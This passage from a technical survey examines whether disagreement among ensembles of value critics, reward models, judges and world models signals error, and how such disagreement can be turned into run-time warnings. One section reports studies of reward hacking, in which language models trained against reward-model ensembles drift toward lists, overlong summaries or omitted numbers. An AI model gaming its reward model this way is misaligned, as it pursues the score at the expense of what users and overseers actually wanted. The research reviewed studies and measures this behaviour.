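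The team also tried the check on ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot. A policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body failed the check because the variance was too high. After training with up to 3 kg, the policy passed and carried a 3 kg load, which was within the training range, over three surfaces without a failure. The result supports using variance to check properties the designers thought to vary, but not those they overlooked.

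The data for the hardware check also came from a safe default policy. The critics' agreement about that policy's actions does not show that their estimates are accurate for the new policy's actions.

### Classifiers, reward models and judges

Other kinds of learned predictors also share errors. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) measured how often two networks gave the same wrong answer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the networks started from the same weights and trained on different halves of the data, and the ensemble also included networks made by blending their weights. In the other, the networks started from different weights.

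| Network type | Same wrong answer, same start | Same wrong answer, different starts | Ensemble accuracy, same start | Ensemble accuracy, different starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 19.7% | 10.5% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| VGG | 19.6% | 11.2% | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Simple multilayer network | 24.5% | 18.5% | 50.4% | 52.1% |

Different starting weights nearly halved the shared errors of the ResNet and VGG networks, two common designs for processing images. Two ResNets with different starting weights were still both wrong on 18.6% of the images, and on more than half of those they chose the same wrong class. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other classes, the two networks' wrong answers would match about one time in nine.

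Reward models, unlike classifiers, are used with a policy that searches for their errors. A reward model is a network that learns from human preferences to score text, and the policy is a language model trained to produce text with high scores. Exploiting errors in these scores is known as reward hacking. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied whether ensembles prevent it. Their models are small and old by current standards, and the reward models they combined have at most 3 billion parameters, but the experiment is unusually thorough. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs.

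The 25 models were about equally accurate on text like their training data. They disagreed more about the text that a language model produced after training against one of them, so disagreement did detect part of the problem. Ensembles of five reduced reward hacking but did not stop it:

- A chat assistant began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, compared with about 50% after training against the ensemble.
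- Summaries of online posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

In each case, the individual members showed a similar tendency to the ensemble. For example, human raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training amplified this preference far beyond its strength in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the language model produces outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean performed about the same as using the mean alone, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

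Afrin and Shihab (2026) measured shared error in recent evaluators, including reward models and language models that judge other models' answers. A panel of four provided only as much information as about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. This estimate is uncertain because errors were measured against another learned judge. Independent noise in that judge's scores would inflate the correlation, while mistakes it shared with the panel would not be counted as errors.

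A second test avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, five judges scored them, and each rule used the scores to select one. On the 120 test problems, the plain mean selected a correct answer 12 times, while the minimum and a penalty on disagreement each did so 13 times. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems, so all three rules usually failed to select a correct answer when one was available. The differences between the rules were well within the statistical uncertainty, and any real difference would be hard to detect with a model that so rarely answers correctly.

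The ensemble was still better than a single judge. Averaged over all the judges, using five instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced how much the judges overrated the selected answers. Averaging removed some of the errors, as the correlation formula predicts, but penalizing disagreement added no measurable benefit.

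### Can designers make the errors differ?

A designer might lower the correlation ρ between ensemble members by varying their architecture, data or pretraining. Several of these experiments support this. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that image classifiers trained from different random starts differed much more in their predictions than networks sampled from around a single training run. The contrast was stronger for harder problems and more powerful networks. But members of critic ensembles usually have different starting weights already, so the errors that remain persist despite this kind of variation.

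Reward models in an ensemble can also differ in their pretraining. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization tests, a language model wrote several candidate summaries and a reward model selected the best. A larger reward model then compared the selected summaries with the language model's ordinary output. It rated the selected summary higher in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning, and 90% with one that also varied the pretraining. But varying the pretraining hardly helped when the goal was factual accuracy, perhaps because all the models rewarded writing very little.

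Later research on reward models supports the same conclusion. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA modules, small trainable additions inside a shared network, prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of linear output layers. There is less evidence about different architectures. Afrin and Shihab could not compare judges from the same model family with judges from different families, because both of their two-judge panels in the relevant test came from one family.

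A lower correlation is useful only if the shared part of the error shrinks. Suppose the error variance of 100 consists of a shared part of 75 and an individual part of 25, so ρ is 0.75. A designer could reduce ρ to 0.25 in two ways:

| Change | Shared part | Individual part | ρ | Typical error of a large ensemble's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 25 | 0.75 | 8.7 |
| Replace shared error with individual error | 25 | 75 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
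| Add individual error only | 75 | 225 | 0.25 | 8.7 |

In the last row, the members disagree much more, but their mean is no more accurate. A loss term like EDAC's could have this effect. Dividing the log among the critics carries a similar risk, because each critic then learns from fewer records and makes larger errors of its own. A designer has to compare the predictions with actual returns to tell the last two rows apart.

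Using different architectures would not remove every shared error. If the warehouse's counter records every delivery twice, four critics with four different designs will all learn that going straight is worth 16.

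## Does disagreement track error? The measurements

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all ensemble members share. How much of the error is shared in practice has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from theory. Researchers have tested whether disagreement predicts missing data, variation between training runs, and the actual error of the value estimates. It may predict one of these without predicting the others.

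### Three separate questions

An experimenter can test whether disagreement detects missing data by removing a region from the training data, training the critics on the rest, and checking whether they disagree more in that region than elsewhere. This test doesn't require true values, because the experimenter knows which data are missing.

The experimenter can also check whether disagreement within one training run predicts how much the learned values differ between runs. This requires training the same agent with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the agent's starting weights and all its later random choices, and agents with different seeds often learn different values. This test doesn't need true values either.

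Value error is the distance between a prediction and the true Q-value. To estimate the true value, the experimenter runs the policy from the given state and action (a rollout) and adds up the discounted rewards. Penalties and warnings are usually meant to respond to this error, which is also the hardest of the three to measure.

Data can be missing and a value estimate can be wrong without critics disagreeing. For example, there are no data on the untried wide exit and its predicted value is too high, yet critics can agree on that value both within each run and across runs.

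### Rank correlation and AUC

Most of these studies report one of two measures. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each number with its position in the sorted list and then correlates the positions. It is 1 if disagreement and error put the cases in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of cases and dᵢ is the difference between case i's two positions. Because only the order counts, it doesn't matter that the size of the disagreement depends on the task and the design.

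AUC is the AUROC from Diaz-Bone and colleagues' tests, here the chance that a random case from a target group has higher disagreement than a random case outside it. The target group might be the actions missing from the data, or the predictions with the largest errors. Here are six actions for the robot:

| Action | In the log? | Disagreement | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.1 | 0.3 |
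| B | yes | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | yes | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | no | 3 | 7 |
| E | no | 4 | 9 |
| F | no | 5 | 2 |

Disagreement separates the untried actions from the recorded ones perfectly, so its AUC for detecting missing data is 1. Its AUC for detecting errors above 5 is 0.75. Across all the actions, its rank correlation with error is 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. But among the three untried actions alone, the correlation is −0.5, and the one with the most disagreement has the smallest error.

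The high overall figure comes from the difference between the two groups. Disagreement would help a robot choose between a recorded action and an untried one, but it would mislead a robot choosing among D, E and F. An and colleagues compared random actions with recorded ones for SAC-N, so they tested only the difference between groups.

### What a rollout can stand for

A Q-value is an average over possible outcomes, and a single rollout gives just one of them. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, make this point about their own measurements. If a prediction is Q̂, the true value is Q and a rollout returns G, the expected squared difference is

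$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q - G)^2\big] = (\hat Q - Q)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The second term is aleatoric, and no critic can reduce it. Going straight yields 16 half the time and 0 otherwise, so a critic that predicts 8 is exactly correct, but its prediction differs from any individual rollout by 8. If the critic predicts 6 for the right turn, which always yields 2, its prediction differs from any rollout by only 4. Measuring error against individual rollouts would therefore rank the correct prediction as the worse one, and an ensemble that correctly disagreed only about the right turn would score poorly.

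Averaging rollouts from the same state and action solves this problem. With 100 rollouts, the standard error for going straight falls from 8 to 0.8. This usually requires a simulator, because a physical robot usually cannot return to the same state 100 times.

Even a perfect average of returns gives the value of the policy that ran, which may be far below the value of the best policy. That policy must also be the one whose value the critic learned to estimate. Many tests switch off the randomness in a policy's choices, although its critic learned from data that included it. SAC's critics include a reward for varied behavior in their value estimates, so a fair comparison has to add that reward to the return too.

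Rollouts also cover only the actions the policy takes. Measuring the error for any other action requires making the agent take that action and then follow the policy.

### Withholding part of the data

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compares disagreement with both missing data and value error. The agent must keep its average costs, such as a cost for large actions, within a budget. Five critics predict the discounted future cost of an action, and the policy update penalizes actions on which they disagree.

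The critics are separate networks with different starting weights, and each ignores a random 20% of the records at every update. However, all five learn from one target:

$$y = c + \gamma\, V_c(s')$$

Here c is the observed cost and V_c is a separate network that predicts future cost from the state alone. If V_c is too high at the next state, all five critics can learn the same error without disagreeing. As in SAC-N, the shared target also prevents disagreement at later states from propagating to earlier ones.

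The first test used 15 trained policies, five each for Ant, Hopper and a navigation task called Goal1. Hou and colleagues ran each policy for 20 episodes, which gave 223,607 transitions in total. At every transition, they compared the predicted cost with the discounted cost that actually followed. They calculated each measure separately for every policy and then averaged:

| Target of the prediction | Measure | Result | 95% interval |
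|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | Rank correlation | −0.030 | −0.168 to 0.096 |
| Largest 10% of errors | AUC | 0.520 | 0.455 to 0.589 |
| Randomly altered actions | AUC | 0.568 | 0.528 to 0.607 |
| Boundary events | AUC | 0.868 | 0.734 to 0.968 |

Disagreement was no better than chance at identifying large errors. It was slightly higher for actions altered by adding random noise to the policy's choices, but the agent never executed these actions, so their true costs are unknown.

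The best result was for boundary events, which are states whose observation vector has a magnitude above 15 and where the task adds a penalty. This result comes from only seven of the 15 policies, because the other eight did not meet both boundary events and ordinary states. On Ant, the AUC for boundary events was 0.911, but the average correlation between disagreement and error was −0.22. Disagreement can therefore identify a dangerous kind of state without indicating where the predictions are wrong.

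Noise in the rollouts is probably not the main explanation, at least for Ant and Hopper, because those simulators are deterministic and the policies ran without random choices. But the critics learned from data that included random choices, so some of the measured error may come from this mismatch.

In the second test, Hou and colleagues withheld part of the data. They kept the 15 policies fixed and trained new ensembles on 70% of the recorded episodes, leaving the rest for evaluation. They defined the withheld region in two ways. In one, they withheld the 20% of transitions with the longest observation vectors. In the other, they used fixed random weights to combine each transition's state and action features into a single number, and withheld the 20% with the highest values.

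Training on fewer records could itself increase disagreement, so each ensemble had a control with the same starting weights and the same number of records, drawn at random from all the training episodes. Withholding the region raised the AUC from 0.585 in the controls to 0.753 under the first definition, and from 0.571 to 0.670 under the second. Under the first definition, the ensemble disagreed more about a transition from the withheld region than about one from outside it in about 75 of 100 random pairs, compared with about 59 for the control.

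The team also measured whether withholding the region improved the rank correlation between disagreement and error. They repeated the test with critics trained on Monte Carlo returns, the discounted costs that actually followed each transition. The table gives the gains over the controls, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Withheld region | Training labels | Gain in AUC | Gain in correlation with error |
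|---|---|---|---|
| Long observation vectors | Shared target | 0.168 (0.118 to 0.218) | 0.003 (−0.066 to 0.064) |
| Random combination | Shared target | 0.099 (0.044 to 0.153) | 0.051 (0.003 to 0.102) |
| Long observation vectors | Monte Carlo returns | 0.153 (0.106 to 0.201) | 0.128 (0.040 to 0.243) |
| Random combination | Monte Carlo returns | 0.087 (0.022 to 0.148) | 0.030 (−0.054 to 0.114) |

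With the shared target, the critics clearly disagreed more where data were missing, but their disagreement hardly helped to rank their errors. Training on actual costs improved the ranking for long observation vectors, which supports the explanation that errors in the shared target had hidden the relationship between disagreement and error. The same change did not clearly improve the ranking for the other region, so the shared target may not be the whole problem. Critics can also disagree about an unfamiliar region while their average prediction there is accurate.

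Another control tested whether noisy labels had the same effect as missing data. The team added random noise to the control's targets, as large as their standard deviation. Withholding data still gave a higher AUC, by 0.126 for long observation vectors and 0.110 for the random combination. The difference was positive for 13 of 15 policies under each definition. The results for Goal1 alone were inconclusive, and the correlation with error again showed no improvement.

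These results concern small ensembles of cost critics that share a target. Independent targets, as in MSG, might preserve a stronger link between disagreement and error. Diaz-Bone and colleagues got more encouraging results on the pole task, where carrying uncertainty back through a separate network improved its correlation with the actual value error.

### Errors in rare states

Zhang and colleagues asked the related question of whether an ensemble's predictions stay accurate in rare states. They measured rarity by Mahalanobis distance from the average observation, which adjusts for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the gap between two buses usually varies by 10 seconds, a gap 30 seconds from the average counts as far more unusual than if it usually varied by 60 seconds.

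RE-SAC is a family of ensemble methods built on SAC. The team tested it on four simulated robots and on a simulated bus line, where the agent decides how long each bus waits at a stop. On the robots, they ran each trained agent for 50 episodes and compared its predictions with the return that followed each step. An early version of RE-SAC had the lowest error on three of the four robots, and its errors stayed low in rare states. On the bus line, the errors of SAC and a second baseline rose sharply as states became rarer, while RE-SAC had the lowest error at every level of rarity. Its average error there was 1,647, versus 4,343 for SAC.

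Two steps in the calculation make these errors hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues first rescaled each method's predictions to have the same mean and standard deviation as the returns:

$$\tilde Q = m_G + s_G\,\frac{Q-m_Q}{s_Q}$$

Here m and s are the means and standard deviations of the returns G and the predictions Q. If the three exits are worth 5, 8 and 2, and a critic predicts 45, 48 and 42, its predictions are exactly right after rescaling. Rescaling therefore removes any constant overestimate, including one that all members share.

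For each state, the team then picked the critic whose prediction was closest to the return. An agent cannot do this, because it does not have the return in advance. This choice also favors ensembles that disagree. If three critics predict 4, 10 and 16, the error is zero whether the return is 4, 10 or 16.

The team also reported the error of the members' average prediction, which avoids the second problem but not the first. These figures are averages over the four robots:

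| Method | Best critic, chosen afterwards | Members' average |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 41.6 | 43.0 |
| TD3 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| RE-SAC, early version | 23.3 | 25.0 |
| RE-SAC, main version | 45.0 | 49.1 |

The early version keeps its lead, so the choice of critic does not explain that lead. But all the robot errors come from a single seed, and the main version was less accurate than SAC. The early version trained its critics on a shared minimum, while the main version's targets weighted each critic's own prediction at 75% and the minimum at 25%. Other settings differed too, so the comparison cannot show that independent targets reduce accuracy.

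This study compared the errors of different methods but did not correlate disagreement with error. Low error in rare states would be useful, but an operator couldn't use it to identify which of those states have unreliable estimates.

In a controlled test on the bus line, Zhang and colleagues measured value error without the rescaling. They trained ensembles of ten critics with three seeds, using either the minimum or the mean in the shared target, and kept the rest of the training procedure the same, including a policy step that used the minimum. On average, the critics underestimated the value of their policy by 673 when the target used the minimum and overestimated it by 16 when the target used the mean. The bias was smaller with the mean in every seed. The policies trained with the mean also earned 32,830 more reward in fresh tests, a moderate gain given that SAC scored about −500,000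 in a separate test on the same line.

Taking the ensemble's minimum lowered value estimates here by far more than any overestimate it needed to correct, but this was in online training. Large overestimates and underestimates can also cancel out, leaving an average bias near zero.

### Differences between training runs

The evidence is more favorable for variation between training runs. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each trained two critics, using 18 simulated control tasks and ten seeds per task. For each task, they measured the average difference between the two critics over the first 15 rollouts of training and compared it with the differences in average Q-values between agents with different seeds.

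In a straight-line fit, early disagreement accounted for 77% of the variation across tasks (R² = 0.77, a correlation of about 0.88). Disagreement among the critics of a single run can therefore indicate on which tasks separate runs will learn different values.

The comparison has one point per task, so it does not show that disagreement picks out particular states or actions within a task. Part of the relationship may also come from scale, because both kinds of difference can be larger on a task with larger Q-values.

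Value estimates can also differ between runs without being wrong. Suppose one robot learns to go straight at the junction and its critic predicts 8, while a robot trained with another seed learns to turn left and its critic predicts 5. The predictions differ by 3, but each is correct for its own robot's policy.

Hussing and colleagues' algorithm, QED, makes the policy more random in states where the critics disagree, so that separate runs behave more alike. The method assumes policies that choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the temperature. If two Q-functions differ by at most D in a state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their policies, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most 2D/α. With D = 3 and α = 12, the bound is 0.5.

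This bound depends on how far apart the two Q-functions are, so it holds whether both are accurate or both are badly wrong. In the experiments, QED reduced the divergence between policies from separate runs by up to a factor of about 100 and roughly halved the variance of their returns, but it slowed learning somewhat.

### Predicted features and unfamiliar actions

A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will change in response to actions, so that an agent can plan ahead. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested disagreement among five world models on a simulated running robot. The models had different starting weights but shared a fixed encoder that turns each image into a list of features, and each model predicted the features of future images.

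These are errors in predicted features, not values. A model could mispredict features that have no effect on the reward, or make a small mistake about a foot's position that causes a fall. But the test has one advantage over tests on critics in that its labels come from images of what actually happened and contain no predicted future values.

Disagreement ranked the errors well in familiar conditions but gave practically no information about them in unfamiliar ones. When the starting states and actions came from a policy trained for the task, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). With random actions, it was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080).

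A follow-up experiment varied the starting situations and the future actions separately, in a four-by-four grid from familiar to unfamiliar. The correlation between disagreement and error weakened as either became less familiar. Bellman targets cannot explain this, because the networks were not trained on any. The result is compatible with SAC-N's higher disagreement about random actions. Disagreement can be higher for a whole group of actions without showing which of them have the larger errors, as with the untried actions D, E and F.

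Vakalis then tried to improve the error ranking with a support score, which measures how far the model's features are from its training data. A combined score gave equal weight to this distance and to the disagreement. On the five original networks, it raised the overall rank correlation by 0.024. Vakalis then fixed the formula and applied it to two other kinds of world model:

| World model | Disagreement alone | Support score alone | Combined score |
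|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The combined score was slightly but reliably worse than disagreement alone on both. Vakalis concludes that disagreement is the better default and that anyone adding a support score should retest it for each kind of model. These tests used one task and one way of combining the scores, so a different correction might work.

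Each correlation in this table covers the whole range of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so the contrast between easy and hard conditions may account for part of it, as the contrast between recorded and untried actions did for the robot. This may partly explain why the correlations differ from the result of 0.027 for random actions.

Vakalis also cites findings by Berger and colleagues (2026) on another kind of world model. As the model predicted further ahead, its disagreement could fall while the error in the predicted physical state grew.

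### Earlier results from classifiers

People trust disagreement as a sign of error partly because of results from image classifiers. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same labeled images with different random seeds. The two networks disagreed on about the same share of new images as each one misclassified, so a developer could estimate a network's error rate without labeling any new images.

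The relationship gives an error rate for a whole collection, not for each image. It also implies that the networks share many of their errors. Suppose two networks sort 100 images into two classes, and each gets 10 wrong. If they disagree on 10 images, they must both be wrong on 5 others, so comparing them misses half of each network's errors.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate equals the error rate on average if the ensemble is well calibrated, which roughly means that a class chosen by 70% of the members is correct 70% of the time. The relationship also held approximately for some changes in the type of image, but not for others, such as when networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches.

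In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) pointed out that checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that calibration worsens as the members disagree more, so the estimate is least trustworthy when a warning would be most useful.

Disagreement can also be worse at detecting unfamiliar images than a single network's own uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on 200 classes of photographs and tested them on nine collections of other images. The average AUC was 0.835 for disagreement and 0.860 for the uncertainty in one network's output. Disagreement did best on images that researchers had selected because they fool a network into a confident answer. A critic outputs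 a single number with no measure of confidence, so the single-network method can't be applied directly to Q-values.

### The results side by side

| Study | System | Target of the prediction | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, trained policies | Five cost critics, shared target | Value error | Rank correlation −0.030; AUC 0.520 for the largest errors | Only actions the policies took; one rollout per transition |
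| Hou and colleagues, retraining | Five cost critics, shared target | Missing data | AUC gains of 0.168 and 0.099; little or no gain in correlation with error | Three tasks; data withheld only at the edges |
| Zhang and colleagues, rare states | SAC-based ensembles | Size of errors by rarity, without testing disagreement | Early version most accurate on three of four robots | One seed on the robots; rescaled errors |
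| Zhang and colleagues, bus targets | Ten critics, shared target | Average value bias | −673 with the minimum, +16 with the mean | One online task; three seeds |
| Hussing and colleagues | Two critics per agent | Variation between runs | R² = 0.77 across 18 tasks | Compares tasks, not states; does not measure error |
| Vakalis, five networks | World models with a shared image encoder | Error in predicted features | Rank correlation 0.678 with a task policy, 0.027 with random actions | One task; does not measure value error |
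| Vakalis, support score | Three kinds of world model | Error in predictions of future states | Helped on the first kind, did slight harm on the other two | One formula; one task |
| Jiang and colleagues | Pairs of image classifiers | Error rate on a collection | Close to the disagreement rate | Fails for some changes in the data |
| Kirsch and Gal | Ensembles of classifiers | Calibration | Worse where members disagree more | Classifiers only |
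| Xia and Bouganis | Five image classifiers | Unfamiliar images | Average AUC 0.835, against 0.860 for one network's uncertainty | One network design; no values |

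## Using disagreement as a run-time warning

A rank correlation describes how well disagreement sorts many cases, but a robot in operation has to decide in each case whether to act or hold back. To base that decision on disagreement, a designer needs a scale, a threshold, a fallback action for when disagreement crosses the threshold, and an estimate of how often the warning will be false or missing.

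### A complete rule for a truck

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used ensemble disagreement to rule out actions for a simulated truck on a three-lane highway. Ten networks with random prior functions predict the Q-values of ten actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes. The measure of disagreement is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the predictions divided by their mean. The truck takes the action with the highest mean among those whose coefficient is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it brakes hard and stays in its lane.

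The team set the threshold by observing the ratio in test episodes similar to those used in training. In situations far from the training data, the ensemble's uncertainty was high and the truck took safe actions, while an ordinary DQN agent caused collisions.

For the warehouse robot's four critics, the ratio is 0.07/8 = 0.009 for going straight and 5/13 = 0.38 for the right turn, so a threshold of 0.1 rules out the right turn.

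The fallback can be the hardest part to supply. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) notes that a rule like this works only where designers can define a backup policy. That is easier for a truck, which can usually brake, than for a walking robot, which cannot just stop in mid-stride. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, applies the idea to a power grid, switching from the learned policy to a conservative optimization program when the critics' epistemic uncertainty about the chosen action is too high. The threshold is based on the share of critical states that the operator is willing to miss, and tolerating fewer misses means more frequent fallbacks.

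### Counting the misses

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 1,000 decisions, and its value estimate is badly wrong in 100 of them. In 60 of those, the critics made different errors and mostly disagree. In the other 40, they share an error, and their disagreement looks just like that for a sound estimate. With a threshold of 2, the results might be:

| Value estimate | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
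| Badly wrong, critics differ (60) | 54 | 6 |
| Badly wrong, critics share the error (40) | 2 | 38 |
| Sound (900) | 45 | 855 |

The false alarm rate is 45/900, or 5%, and the miss rate is 44/100, or 44%. Jointly wrong critics account for 38 of the 44 misses.

Lowering the threshold helps very little with errors that the critics share. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 catches all 60 errors on which the critics differ, but flags 20% of the sound estimates. It then also flags only about 20% of the shared errors, because the critics disagree about as much on those as on sound estimates. Misses fall from 44 to 32, while false alarms rise from 45 to 180. The robot falls back 147 more times to catch 12 more errors. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a fallback.

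An operator who investigates only the warnings will find the false alarms but none of the misses. To estimate the miss rate, the operator also has to check some decisions that raised no warning. In this example, 44 of those 899 decisions are wrong, so a random sample of 200 would contain about ten errors.

Differences in run length can also make a warning look better than it is. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested warnings for robot policies that follow written instructions, including one based on how much the policy's actions changed when the instruction was reworded. Successful runs ended after a median of 13 planning steps, while failed runs continued to the time limit, a median of 28 steps. The number of steps alone therefore separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUC of 1. A warning score that simply accumulates over time would look excellent in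 this test even though it would be useless during a run.

The remedy was to compare only runs still in progress at the same step. The AUC for rewording was then only about 0.6 in the first seven steps, compared with 0.836 over whole runs, and every other signal was no better than chance.

A second signal can catch errors that disagreement misses, but the rule for combining the two affects the balance between false alarms and missed failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) used one score for unfamiliar observations and another for erratic actions, neither of which is critic disagreement. Raising an alarm only when both scores exceeded their thresholds gave far fewer false alarms than raising one when either did, and still predicted 91% of the failures. The paper recommends the either-one rule where a failure could injure people. Designers have to test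 a second signal on each system, as Vakalis found with the support score.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

A disagreement threshold of 2 means little outside the task it was chosen for. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the disagreement also grows tenfold, although the critics' estimates are no less reliable. A discount factor closer to 1 gives future rewards more weight, which usually increases both the values and the disagreement. Changing the scale of a prior function also changes the disagreement.

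Dividing by the mean, as the truck does, cancels a change of units but makes the ratio depend on any constant added to the reward. Suppose the designer adds 100 to the reward for every exit. The best exit stays the same, but the ratio for the right turn falls from 0.38 to 5/113 = 0.04, below the threshold of 0.1. The ratio also becomes very large when the mean prediction is close to zero, even when the members barely disagree.

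The scale of disagreement also changes during training. Critics that start with small random weights may all predict about 0 for an exit worth 8, so they agree closely even though they are all wrong. Their predictions then spread out as rewards propagate back through the Bellman targets, and converge again where the data are plentiful. A threshold chosen halfway through training may therefore be wrong for the finished critics.

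One early solution was to take the threshold from the data. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, trained four dynamics models, which predict the next state rather than a value. The disagreement about an action is the largest distance between any two of the predicted next states:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

The threshold is the average disagreement over the dataset plus a multiple of its standard deviation. If the average is 0.2, the standard deviation 0.1 and the multiple 3, the threshold is 0.5. An action whose disagreement exceeds the threshold counts as unknown and leads to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent stays and keeps receiving a penalty.

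This halting rule acts only in the imagined runs that the agent uses for planning, so it shapes the policy before deployment and never stops a real robot. At the time, MOReL had the best average score of the methods compared on 12 D4RL datasets, 64.4 against 54.9 for CQL. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method of its type. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the published code has no HALT state and computes the threshold differently from the paper, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed to the score.

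Kidambi and colleagues also prove that planning in the penalized model cannot overstate a policy's real value by much. The proof assumes a detector that labels an action as known only if the model's error for that action is guaranteed to be small. The ensemble does not provide this guarantee, because its four models can agree on the wrong next state.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a known false alarm rate. It sets aside some data, called the calibration set, and computes a score for each item. Suppose there are 19 scores, and the threshold is the 18th smallest. If a new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 10%. In general, with n scores and a tolerated rate of δ, the threshold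 is the score with rank

$$\lceil (1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil$$

This argument assumes only that the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Their distribution can have any shape. The argument also needs enough data. With five scores and δ = 0.1, the formula gives the sixth smallest score, which does not exist. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which monitors robot policies after deployment, had only five calibration runs on a real robot, so it had to aim for a false alarm rate of 50%.

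*UNIQ* applies the method to ensemble spread. It builds on IQL and trains small groups of networks that predict V(s), the value of a state, from recorded actions. It sets aside a random 20% of the dataset for calibration. The score of a held-out transition is the absolute Bellman residual, the gap between the mean prediction and its own Bellman target:

$$\alpha = \left|\,r + \gamma\,\bar V(s') - \bar V(s)\,\right|$$

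With δ = 0.1, the threshold q̂ is roughly the score that 90% of the calibration transitions stay below. The method then divides the disagreement of three networks by it:

$$u(s) = \frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q}$$

A value of u above 1 is meant to indicate poor coverage. If every reward grows tenfold, so do σ and q̂, and u stays the same. UNIQ recomputes q̂ every 5,000 training steps because the residuals change as the networks learn. It uses u during training to set how cautiously it values each state, but an operator could also use u > 1 as a run-time warning.

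### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the residual of a new transition from the same data, not to the disagreement or the value error. *UNIQ* claims that u exceeds 1 in at most 10% of familiar states, but in its proof it only asserts that disagreement and residuals tend to be large in the same places.

Disagreement can trigger warnings when the mean estimate is correct and miss an error that all the networks share. Suppose that a deterministic task never ends, the discount factor is 0.99, and there are three networks. One predicts every state's value 10 too high, one predicts it exactly, and one predicts it 10 too low. Their mean is correct, so every residual is 0, but the disagreement is 8.2 everywhere and every state triggers a warning. If all three are instead 10 too high, the residual is only 10 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.1, the disagreement is 0, and no state triggers a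 warning.

Random rewards can also distort the scale. If most recorded runs give a reward of either 16 or 0 and the mean prediction is correctly 8, each of those runs has a residual of 8, and q̂ is also 8. A disagreement of 5 about an unfamiliar aisle then gives u = 0.63, which is below the warning level. Another limitation, specific to this design, is that σ depends only on the state, so u cannot single out the untried right turn at a junction the robot knows well.

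On nine D4RL locomotion tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, 83.5 for SAC-N and 92.9 for EDAC. UNIQ used about 250 megabytes of memory, compared with an estimated 2,500 for EDAC. These scores measure how well the policy performed, and the paper includes no count of false alarms or misses.

The evidence that calibration itself helped is weak. On Hopper replay data, *UNIQ* reports that removing calibration lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1, but the two runs also differed in κ, the multiple of the disagreement that the method subtracts in its Bellman targets. When both versions used κ = 1, the one with calibration scored lower, at 13.7 compared with 16.1. Over four tasks, the full method averaged 59.4, while a version with a single network per group, and hence no disagreement, averaged 59.1. All these comparisons used one random seed.

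### When deployment differs from calibration

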